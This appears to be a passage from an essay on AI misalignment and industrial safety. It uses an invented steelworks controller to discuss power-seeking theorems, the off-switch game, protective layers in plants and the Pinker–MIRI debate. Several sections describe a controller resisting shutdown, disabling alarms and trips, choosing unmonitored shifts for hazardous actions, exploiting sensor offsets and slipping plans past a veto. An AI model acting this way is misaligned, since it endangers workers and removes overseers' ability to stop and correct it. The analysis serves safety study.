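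The general theorem also involves counting the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to states. If an agent maximises average reward and can settle in several states, then for any one of them, at least as many assignments favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. The agent cannot leave shutdown once it enters, so under most assignments it must avoid entering. Turner, Smith and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The game ends when a ghost catches the player, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them do not resemble the game's normal score.

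They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can earn from state $s$ under reward function $R$, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The formula averages over many possible reward functions, and it subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the only state available to it. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

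These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments. Turner, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they are superhuman, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal policies which give enough weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

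Two later works relax the assumption that the system acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. A system that has learned some other goal, or a collection of habits, would need a separate argument.

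The theorems are most useful to somebody who doesn't know what the system's goal will be. They give equal weight to a reward function that favors steel and one that favors shutdown, although designers try to choose good rewards. The engineers at the steelworks know that they rewarded tonnage, so they can calculate directly whether preventing a stop would increase the controller's reward.

### Gallow's objection

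In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that random goals would produce much resistance. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail.

He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. How much she values one possible future gives no information about how much she values another. In a one-off decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, so she is as likely to accept a shutdown as to prevent it if those are her only options.

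Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance when there are three or more to choose from, though the bias can be slight. In his illustration, Sia chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Over a series of decisions, Sia also tends to keep her present desires and to make choices that lead to more choices. The second tendency resembles the result of Turner, Smith and colleagues, but Gallow argues that it is not a tendency to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to prefer playing.

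Gallow accepts that Sia might refuse a shutdown intended to change her desires. He concludes that the biases are some reason to worry but do not make catastrophe the default outcome. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, has argued that power-seeking theorems do not show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

Gallow's result does not easily apply to the steelworks controller, because its objective is not a random sample. He mentions that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else, but sets this aside as a fair concern about Bostrom's argument. In a plant, wanting to do the task makes resistance more likely. If the objective is total steel output over 1,000 hours, futures in which the controller keeps running nearly always score higher than those in which it stops early. The values of these futures are closely related, and the controller is no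 longer equally likely to prefer either kind.

This reply works only for objectives that reward continued operation. The engineers could choose a different kind of objective, so the controller's incentive to resist being stopped depends on their design and is not an unavoidable result of intelligence.

### Making the controller indifferent

An agent that allows people to switch it off is called corrigible. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky tried to modify an agent's utility function so that it would accept a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Soares and his colleagues found that such an agent can at best be indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

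In the 1,000-hour example, the engineers could award the controller 900 units if they stop it at hour 100. It would then score 1,000 whether or not they stopped it, so it would not give up 5 units to prevent the stop. But it would have no reason to protect the switch. If cutting the switch's cable saved electricity worth 0.01 units, the controller would cut it. The engineers would also have to set the award accurately. If they offered 950, the controller would score 1,050 if stopped, so it would have an incentive to provoke a shutdown.

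### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues propose making the machine uncertain about what people want. They model this as a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

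$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who knows the action's true value, the person will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

This advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or harmful, deferring is worth $6 - 14e$. An error rate of 10% reduces its value to 4.6. Above about 43%, the robot does better by switching itself off than by deferring. It already prefers switching off to acting, because it expects the action to do more harm than good.

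The more dangerous case is a robot that is confident the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act immediately | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, but its advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. With the fallible judge, the robot does better to bypass the off switch once its confidence exceeds about 95%. By its own estimate, it would be protecting the person from a mistake, but if that estimate is wrong, it has removed the person's chance to correct it.

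Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, and $\pi'$ is the slope of that function. $C$ is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is much more likely to allow good actions than bad ones. The second is what the overrides would cost if they were random. A stop that has nothing to do with the action's value, such as a lightning strike, gives the robot no useful information and therefore no reason to accept it.

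A machine is sometimes right to ignore a stop command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. The problem is less obvious in a plant. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so a supervisor without a working gas meter could approve slower fans in good faith, and a controller that deferred to that supervisor would not save the crew.

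Later work covers more general kinds of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever form its beliefs and the person's irrationality take. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty may not be enough.

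Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making the robot more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their game has a single round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

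The original steelworks controller has none of this uncertainty, because it treats tonnage as its whole objective. When a supervisor reaches for the button, a robot in the off-switch game takes this as evidence that slowing the fans is a mistake, but the controller treats it only as a threat to the day's output.

### Which version needs resistance

The plant-scale version doesn't require the controller to resist being stopped if the gas kills the crew before anyone can intervene, although automatic trips might act sooner than a person could. A slower accident, such as the five weeks of turbine wear in Arnold and Toner's blackout story, can happen only if the owners fail to notice or the controller stops them from intervening.

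The world-scale version of the scenario requires the controller to resist, because people would try to stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith contrasts a capable system seeking power, which would work against the people trying to stop it, with contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises:

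1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as strategy or engineering.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
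4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The probability of each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes in the probabilities of the premises can produce a change of this size. To illustrate with figures that are not Carlsmith's, six premises at 60% each give about 5%, and six at 70% give about 12%.

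In some recent experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Resisting shutdown at world scale requires much more, because the system has to keep defeating people who know about the problem and can change their methods. An ordinary plant controller would not meet Carlsmith's first premise. It might learn to keep a stop signal from reaching the furnaces, but it would have no model of the grid operator, the police or the government, any of which could still cut off its power.

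## What stands between a controller and an accident in a working plant

In the story, one controller runs the steelworks' furnaces, fans and yard lights, and nothing else limits what it does. Real plants divide this work among several layers of control and have separate protective equipment that can stop the process whatever the controllers do.

### The layers of control

The lowest layer consists of feedback loops. Each loop holds one measurement, such as a temperature or the level in a tank, at its setpoint. Most of them use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. As Brandner and Lucia write it, the loop's output is

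$$u = u_{ss} + K_P\,e + K_I \sum e\,\Delta t + K_D\,\dot e$$

where $u_{ss}$ is the output that suits steady running and $e$ is the error, the difference between the measurement and the setpoint. The three corrections respond to the present error, its running total and its rate of change, and engineers tune the gains $K$. Suppose a tank is 2 cm too full, $K_P$ is 5 and the other gains are zero. The loop then opens the outlet valve 10 percentage points further than usual. Like a thermostat, it compares no plans.

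One loop can also provide the setpoint for another. In a chemical reactor, a slow loop measures the temperature of the contents and sets a target temperature for the jacket around them, and a faster loop holds the jacket at that temperature.

Above the loops, many plants use model predictive control, the constrained planning method described earlier. Among the plans that satisfy its constraints, the controller picks the one with the lowest total cost, usually for straying from the targets and for moving the equipment. It carries out only the first move, then takes new measurements and plans again. The usual way to allow for events after the plan's last step is to add an estimated cost for the final state (Braniff and Tian, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*). If neither that estimate nor the constraints cover a slow build-up of gas, the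 plan will not account for it.

Economic optimisation sets the targets for the layers below it. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, call this setpoint scheduling. If prices change much more slowly than the process, the optimiser can calculate the best steady state in a series of separate calculations. If electricity prices move about as fast as the process responds, it has to plan a sequence of settings. The steelworks controller mostly does this kind of work.

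| Layer | What it optimises | How far ahead it plans | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Nothing beyond the error in one measurement | It only reacts | One valve, motor or heater |
| Model predictive control | Cost of deviations, within constraints | Usually minutes to hours | Setpoints of several loops |
| Economic optimisation | Profit, output or energy use | Usually hours to days | Targets for the layers below |

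Researchers have put learned controllers into each of these layers. Bloor and colleagues describe a system that trains on many simulated processes so that it can quickly tune the PID loops of a new process, and another that updates a predictive controller's model as a catalyst wears out. In their own design, a learned scheduler sets targets for a predictive controller, which will reject a dangerous target only if its constraints cover the hazard.

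Plants have been slow to adopt such systems. Braniff and Tian say this is because the systems are hard to interpret and because people distrust exploration, in which a learning system tries untested actions to see what happens.

### Learned controllers in service

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller sets two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. The owners chose this task because conventional control had not solved it, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller.

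Yokogawa trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its decisions with past and live data, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Finally, the controller ran the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specification and that the process needed monitoring but essentially no human intervention. The controller had to stay within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown remained active.

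ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant from JSR, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. An ENEOS manager told the conference that the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. All these results come from the companies involved, but the basic design is clear enough. The controller has a small set of possible actions, its goal already includes the liquid level, and it is, in the manager's words, "never the only safety barrier".

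A more recent deployment handles a more dangerous process, the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. These gases usually include hydrogen sulphide, which can kill within minutes at high concentrations. Several coordinated agents now control the unit directly, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). In early results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa again started with a simulator and extended control in stages. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks and other safety functions stayed fully intact. It also presents the agents' ability to adapt to situations outside their training as an advantage,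 but this would probably concern a safety engineer, because nobody has tested what the agents do in those situations.

The most detailed public account, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller was rewarded only for reducing energy use. That reward alone would be highest with the cooling plant switched off, so constraints had to cover everything the occupants cared about.

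Every five minutes the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It worked in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and whether each combination would break any of 24 further constraints on sensor readings.
3. It discarded combinations that were predicted to break a constraint, allowing for disagreement among the networks. If the limit was 45°F, the average prediction 44.5 and the standard deviation 0.7, it would reject the combination, because 45.2 is over the limit.
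4. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried another promising one in order to learn.

A set of simple rules decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The building's conventional controller was in control by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to hand control to the learned one. If the learned controller broke a constraint by too much or found no permitted action, control went back to the conventional system until someone flipped the switch again.

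The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The learned controller saved about 9% of the energy at the university and 13% at the complex, and broke the constraints about as often as the conventional one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts these trials as evidence but notes that they were experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe the algorithm there as similar to theirs.

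Two of the difficulties the researchers report are directly relevant to the steelworks. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable but found it very hard to list all such situations in advance. Early versions of the neural networks also predicted well while ignoring the controller's own actions. The conventional controller had hardly varied some of its settings, so the data contained almost no information about what those settings did. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem, and the researchers discovered it only by checking whether the predictions changed sensibly when they altered one setting at a time.

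Many newer systems only advise operators. The chemical company Evonik has introduced models that recommend operating conditions at sites in Germany and Belgium. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators review the recommendations before changing anything, and that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6%. Evonik is also developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) describes a more ambitious trial in live production at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi, where the owners want AI to run the control room. The advertised gains, such as 20% less downtime, are still potential.

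### Language-model agents in plants

Systems based on large language models are mostly further removed from direct control of the plant. Emerson (2026) announced agents that work under a user's direction to help engineers use its process-simulation and refinery-planning software. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* finds that agents in industry mainly coordinate work and make recommendations, and that few are in production use.

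This may change. Sight Machine (2026) announced teams of agents for factories, and its head of product says operations teams give each agent an objective, such as maximising throughput. The agents start by making recommendations, and manufacturers can let them control particular settings directly as they prove reliable.

The steelworks owners chose an objective very close to maximum throughput. Starting with recommendations is sensible, but it is a weaker test than it looks, because when an operator rejects a bad recommendation, nobody sees what it would have done. If operators reject one recommendation in 500 and an agent makes 100 a day, it would take about one action every five days under direct control that operators would have rejected. The manufacturer therefore needs to count the rejections as well as the good results.

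### Protective layers and the accident rate

No trial of practical length can show that a controller is safe enough without other protection. A controller that causes dangerous upsets at random, once every 16 months on average, still has about a 5% chance of running for four years without one. Plants that need accidents to be far rarer than that rely on protective layers.

Two international standards cover the automatic part of this protection. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. An automatic trip has a sensor, a logic unit that decides whether the reading is dangerous, and a device such as a valve that shuts the process down. The standards rate this whole chain by how often it fails when needed, using safety integrity levels (SILs). For a trip that is needed no more than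 about once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers estimate how often a dangerous upset will occur and multiply by the chance that each layer fails. Consider an invented pressure vessel that suffers a dangerous upset 0.1 times a year. An alarm tells an operator to act, which fails one time in 10. An automatic trip fails one time in 100, and so does a spring-loaded relief valve. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

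$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \text{ per year}$$

Suppose the owners install a controller that runs the vessel closer to its limits and causes one upset a year. The accident rate rises to one per 100,000 years. If the controller can also change the alarm and trip settings, and sets them so that neither responds, only the relief valve is left and the rate rises to one per 100 years.

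| Controller | Upsets per year | Layers still working | One accident per | Chance of an accident in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.1 | All three | 1,000,000 years | 0.003% |
| Runs close to limits | 1 | All three | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Also disables alarm and trip | 1 | Relief valve | 100 years | 26% |

The controller's objective led it to run the plant more aggressively, which made accidents ten times as likely. Its access to the settings was the larger problem, because that access made accidents another thousand times as likely.

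Even a well-made controller can run a plant closer to its limits. Yokogawa explains that advanced process control reduces fluctuations, which lets a plant operate nearer the point of best performance. Suppose a vessel's limit is 10 bar, and its pressure averages 8 bar with a standard deviation of 0.5. A better controller halves the standard deviation, so the owners let the average rise to 9. The limit is still four standard deviations away, so ordinary fluctuations are no more likely to reach it. But an unusual batch of feed that raises the pressure by 1.5 bar would now push it over the limit, to 10.5 bar instead of 9.5.

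IEC 61511 limits how much a plant's owners can rely on an ordinary controller. Unless they build the control system to the safety standard, they can't assume that it causes dangerous failures less often than about once in 11 years, however good its record. They also can't claim that a protective function inside that system reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. These rules predate the use of learned controllers in plants but suit such controllers well, because the protection doesn't depend on the controller's goal.

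The accident rate still depends on how often the controller causes an upset. An optimiser with a bad objective might return to the same dangerous state every day. With 365 upsets a year and all three layers working, the invented vessel would have an accident about once every 270 years. That figure is probably optimistic, because operators who hear the same alarm every day stop responding to it.

### How the layers lose their independence

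The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. The most obvious way for a controller to break that independence is through write access to the safety settings, as when the grid agent described earlier loosened the thresholds for protective shutdowns. A controller could do this without a plan to defeat the safety system, if it is allowed to adjust alarm and trip settings and finds that production goes up when they do. A controller that can write only to the furnace and fan setpoints cannot change those settings, and no controller can retune a spring-loaded valve over a network.

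Shared sensors can do similar damage even if nobody changes a setting. Suppose the trip fails only when its pressure sensor fails, and the alarm reads the same sensor. The alarm then fails whenever the trip does, so both fail one time in 100 instead of one in 1,000. With one upset a year, the accident rate rises from one per 100,000 years to one per 10,000.

The risk is higher if the controller also uses that sensor, because a single fault can then cause the upset and hide it. If the reading sticks at a low value, the controller keeps raising the pressure while the alarm and the trip do nothing. Only the relief valve remains, so a sensor that sticks this way once in ten years would cause an accident about once in 1,000 years.

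The cooling trials produced a harmless example of a controller using a faulty sensor. At one site, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main water supply, where the limit was 45°F. Luo and colleagues found that their controller had learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. This saved energy and respected the limit, provided the supply sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2°F low, the water would have been 2°F over the limit while the reading still showed 45°F. A separate sensor that the controller does not optimise against could reveal such an error.

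Plant staff also switch protection off on purpose, for example to test a trip without stopping production. If the invented vessel's trip is bypassed 5% of the time, its chance of failing when needed rises from 1% to about 6%, and accidents become six times as likely. A controller that can detect the bypass may make this worse. A controller that maximises output has a reason to stay below the limit while the trip is active, because going over it stops production, but it loses that reason during a bypass.

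A controller can also treat a working trip as a target. Suppose the engineers at the invented steelworks install a trip that cuts power to the furnaces at 100 ppm of carbon monoxide. The controller would learn to hold the gas just below 100 ppm, which allows about 91 units of production. The trip would never operate, and the crew would breathe carbon monoxide at several times the usual limit for a full shift. The trip would prevent sudden deaths, but somebody would still have to set a lower limit for everyday exposure.

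All of this protection is designed for hazards that someone has identified. Engineers normally look for ways the plant could hurt people before they choose protective layers, and they design each layer for a particular danger. A relief valve protects against pressure but not against gas in the hall. If nobody thought that the fans might slow down while the furnaces were running, there may be no protective layer for that case, in which case the accident rate is the same as the upset rate.

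Suppose a careful analysis of the invented vessel gives one accident per million years but misses a hazard that causes one every 10,000 years. The true rate is then about 100 times the calculated one. A controller that searches more widely than human operators is more likely to reach hazards the analysis missed, and that may matter more than any increase in the upsets engineers already know about.

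The steelworks story depends on the fifth assumption holding for carbon monoxide in particular. A fan interlock would be enough to prevent the accident. It would cut power to the furnaces unless a flow switch in the duct, wired separately from the controller, detected moving air. Slowing the fans would then stop steel production, so the controller would have a reason to keep them running.

### Guidance, standards and law

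The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with eight other US and foreign agencies. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for these systems, because such AI can be unreliable and invent information.

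Its other recommendations match the arithmetic above fairly well. Owners should limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, and make sure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI and give it no lasting access back in. That can work for a purely advisory system, but a controller that moves valves needs lasting access, so it has to be protected in other ways. CISA suggests thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person has to intervene.

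A human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than an independent trip. The guidance, which is voluntary, warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. False alarms from the AI can also distract operators. In the invented vessel, accidents are five times as likely if the operator fails half the time instead of one time in 10.

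Technical standards give less help with learned systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction in software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a hard-wired trip in a plant with a learned controller. The report sets no requirements, but the same committee has been working on a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. CISA notes that AI standards are still mostly written for office-type computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

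The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the systems' lives, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain other critical infrastructure. AI safety components of some regulated products that need an outside assessment are also high-risk.

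These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the infrastructure cases and August 2027 for the products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Act may not cover the steelworks controller. Steelworks are not on the list of critical infrastructure, and a system that schedules furnaces is not meant to perform a safety function. As adopted in 2024, the Act's definition of a safety component also includes any component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, so a regulator might argue that the controller qualifies. But a controller that slows the fans to make more steel is doing what its objective rewards, so it has not failed or malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

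## Whether a system that understands its instructions would still pursue the wrong goal

A common objection to the steelworks story is that a system clever enough to run the plant would know that "maximise output" does not mean "kill the crew". The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known version in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), which describes the fear that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, not caring about the people who drowned.

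Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because they depend on two implausible premises. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are what intelligence consists of, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

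His point about testing concerns the fourth assumption and is somewhat persuasive for a plant. He notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. But these statistics cover hazards that have already hurt people, so they are less help to the first plant that installs a new kind of controller.

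Pinker's objection about misunderstanding doesn't apply to most plant controllers. The learned controllers that run distillation columns and cooling systems maximise a number, such as tonnes per day, and don't process language, so they have no instructions to misread. They don't need to be brilliant to do harm either, since a fairly good model of the furnaces and fans is enough. The objection matters more for systems that understand language, which plant owners are only starting to connect to their equipment.

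### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The usual reply is that a system can know what people want without adopting it as a goal. Suppose the steelworks controller understands that its engineers want the crew alive, but its objective is still tonnage. That knowledge improves its predictions but doesn't change its objective.

Slowing the fans for an eight-hour shift gains 40 tonnes. If a supervisor notices and shuts the plant for eight hours, the controller loses about 2,000 tonnes. Slowing the fans therefore raises its expected tonnage whenever the chance of being noticed is below about 2%. A controller that knew nothing about supervisors would slow the fans whenever power was short, and somebody would probably catch it early. Understanding people makes this controller more dangerous because it can pick the shifts when nobody is checking.

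Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, made the same reply with an analogy in their 2017 technical agenda. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not then decide that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but do not want to adopt its aim. The analogy is imperfect, because engineers can inspect a controller and retrain it when they find a mismatch, whereas natural selection cannot do this to people.

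*The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, a 2013 essay by another MIRI researcher, Rob Bensinger, discusses an obvious remedy, which is to tell the AI to replace its values with better ones once it is clever enough to understand them. But the programmers would have to put that instruction into code too, and the AI would follow the code as written, including any mistake in it.

These replies rest on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012 and which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Pinker almost accepts it when he writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence." He uses this to argue that a clever AI need not want to dominate anyone, but the same reasoning implies that it need not want to protect anyone either.

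His claim about conflicting goals doesn't close this gap, because a system can balance only the goals it has. To weigh steel against lives, the controller needs a value for $c$ in $U = T - cD$. If its objective is $T$ alone, it has no conflicting goals to balance.

Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think a good enough reasoner would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue more narrowly that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outperformed people at everything would presumably be able to reflect on its goals, while the thesis is plausible mainly for skill at finding means to a given end. If they are right, this is a problem for the world-scale version of the scenario, but the steelworks controller needs only skill at finding means.

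The orthogonality thesis implies that a clever system could have a terrible goal. A more practical criticism is that it gives no probability of this happening, and developers do not pick goals at random. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be much more likely to end up with roughly human aims than a program written from scratch.

### How language models changed the dispute

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user wants to save his mother from a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he tells it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that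 "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay was about the complexity of human values, which matters because it determines how much someone would have to get into an AI's preferences. Many readers had taken the essay as a warning that AI systems would fail to understand what people mean, a reading he rejected.

GPT-4 usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought. He agrees that they never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. His argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, the problem of producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. This requires more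 than an AI that understands human values, but it doesn't require the AI to care about them.

GPT-4 answers questions about human values when asked, and Barnett thought its judgement was approaching that of an average person. An AI that understood human values but lied or stayed silent might be useless for identifying them. He accepted that GPT-4's ability to answer would not make an AI care about the answers, but he cited essays and talks in which MIRI's researchers had described value identification as difficult in its own right. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

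Barnett's point bears on the first assumption. The steelworks engineers could show a present-day language model their objective, tonnes per day, and ask what that objective leaves out. Carbon monoxide is a well-known hazard in steelmaking, so the model's first answer would very likely include ventilation. This would help only if the engineers asked the question and acted on the answer.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his view, accurate prediction is theoretically straightforward but shaping an AI's preferences is not, and the complexity of human values makes the second task harder however good the predictions are. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early, and that this changed some of their models.

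In the discussion under Barnett's post, another critic pointed out that a program that asks GPT what is good can be very short, but so can one that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers. Someone objected that the comparison is unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and would lack the context of the decision, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision.

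*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* considers whether GPT-4 predicts human morality without caring about it. Barnett finds this possible but less plausible than the simpler explanation that its alignment generalises well. He adds that GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't immediately imply that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI in the discussion, went further than Yudkowsky by accepting that current language models do care about people's preferences. He argued that the difficulty is making powerful models care robustly. They would have to have no competing aims, generalise correctly, and keep behaving well under much greater optimisation pressure.

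Pressure from the controller's search can defeat a veto that is rarely wrong. Suppose the steelworks uses a language model to veto dangerous plans, and the model wrongly approves one in every 1,000 lethal plans. The controller searches 100,000 plans, of which 20,000 are lethal, and carries out the approved plan that makes the most steel. About 20 lethal plans get past the veto. Slowing the fans increases steel output, so the controller will probably choose one of those 20. The same veto would work very well for a human operator who proposed one plan a day.

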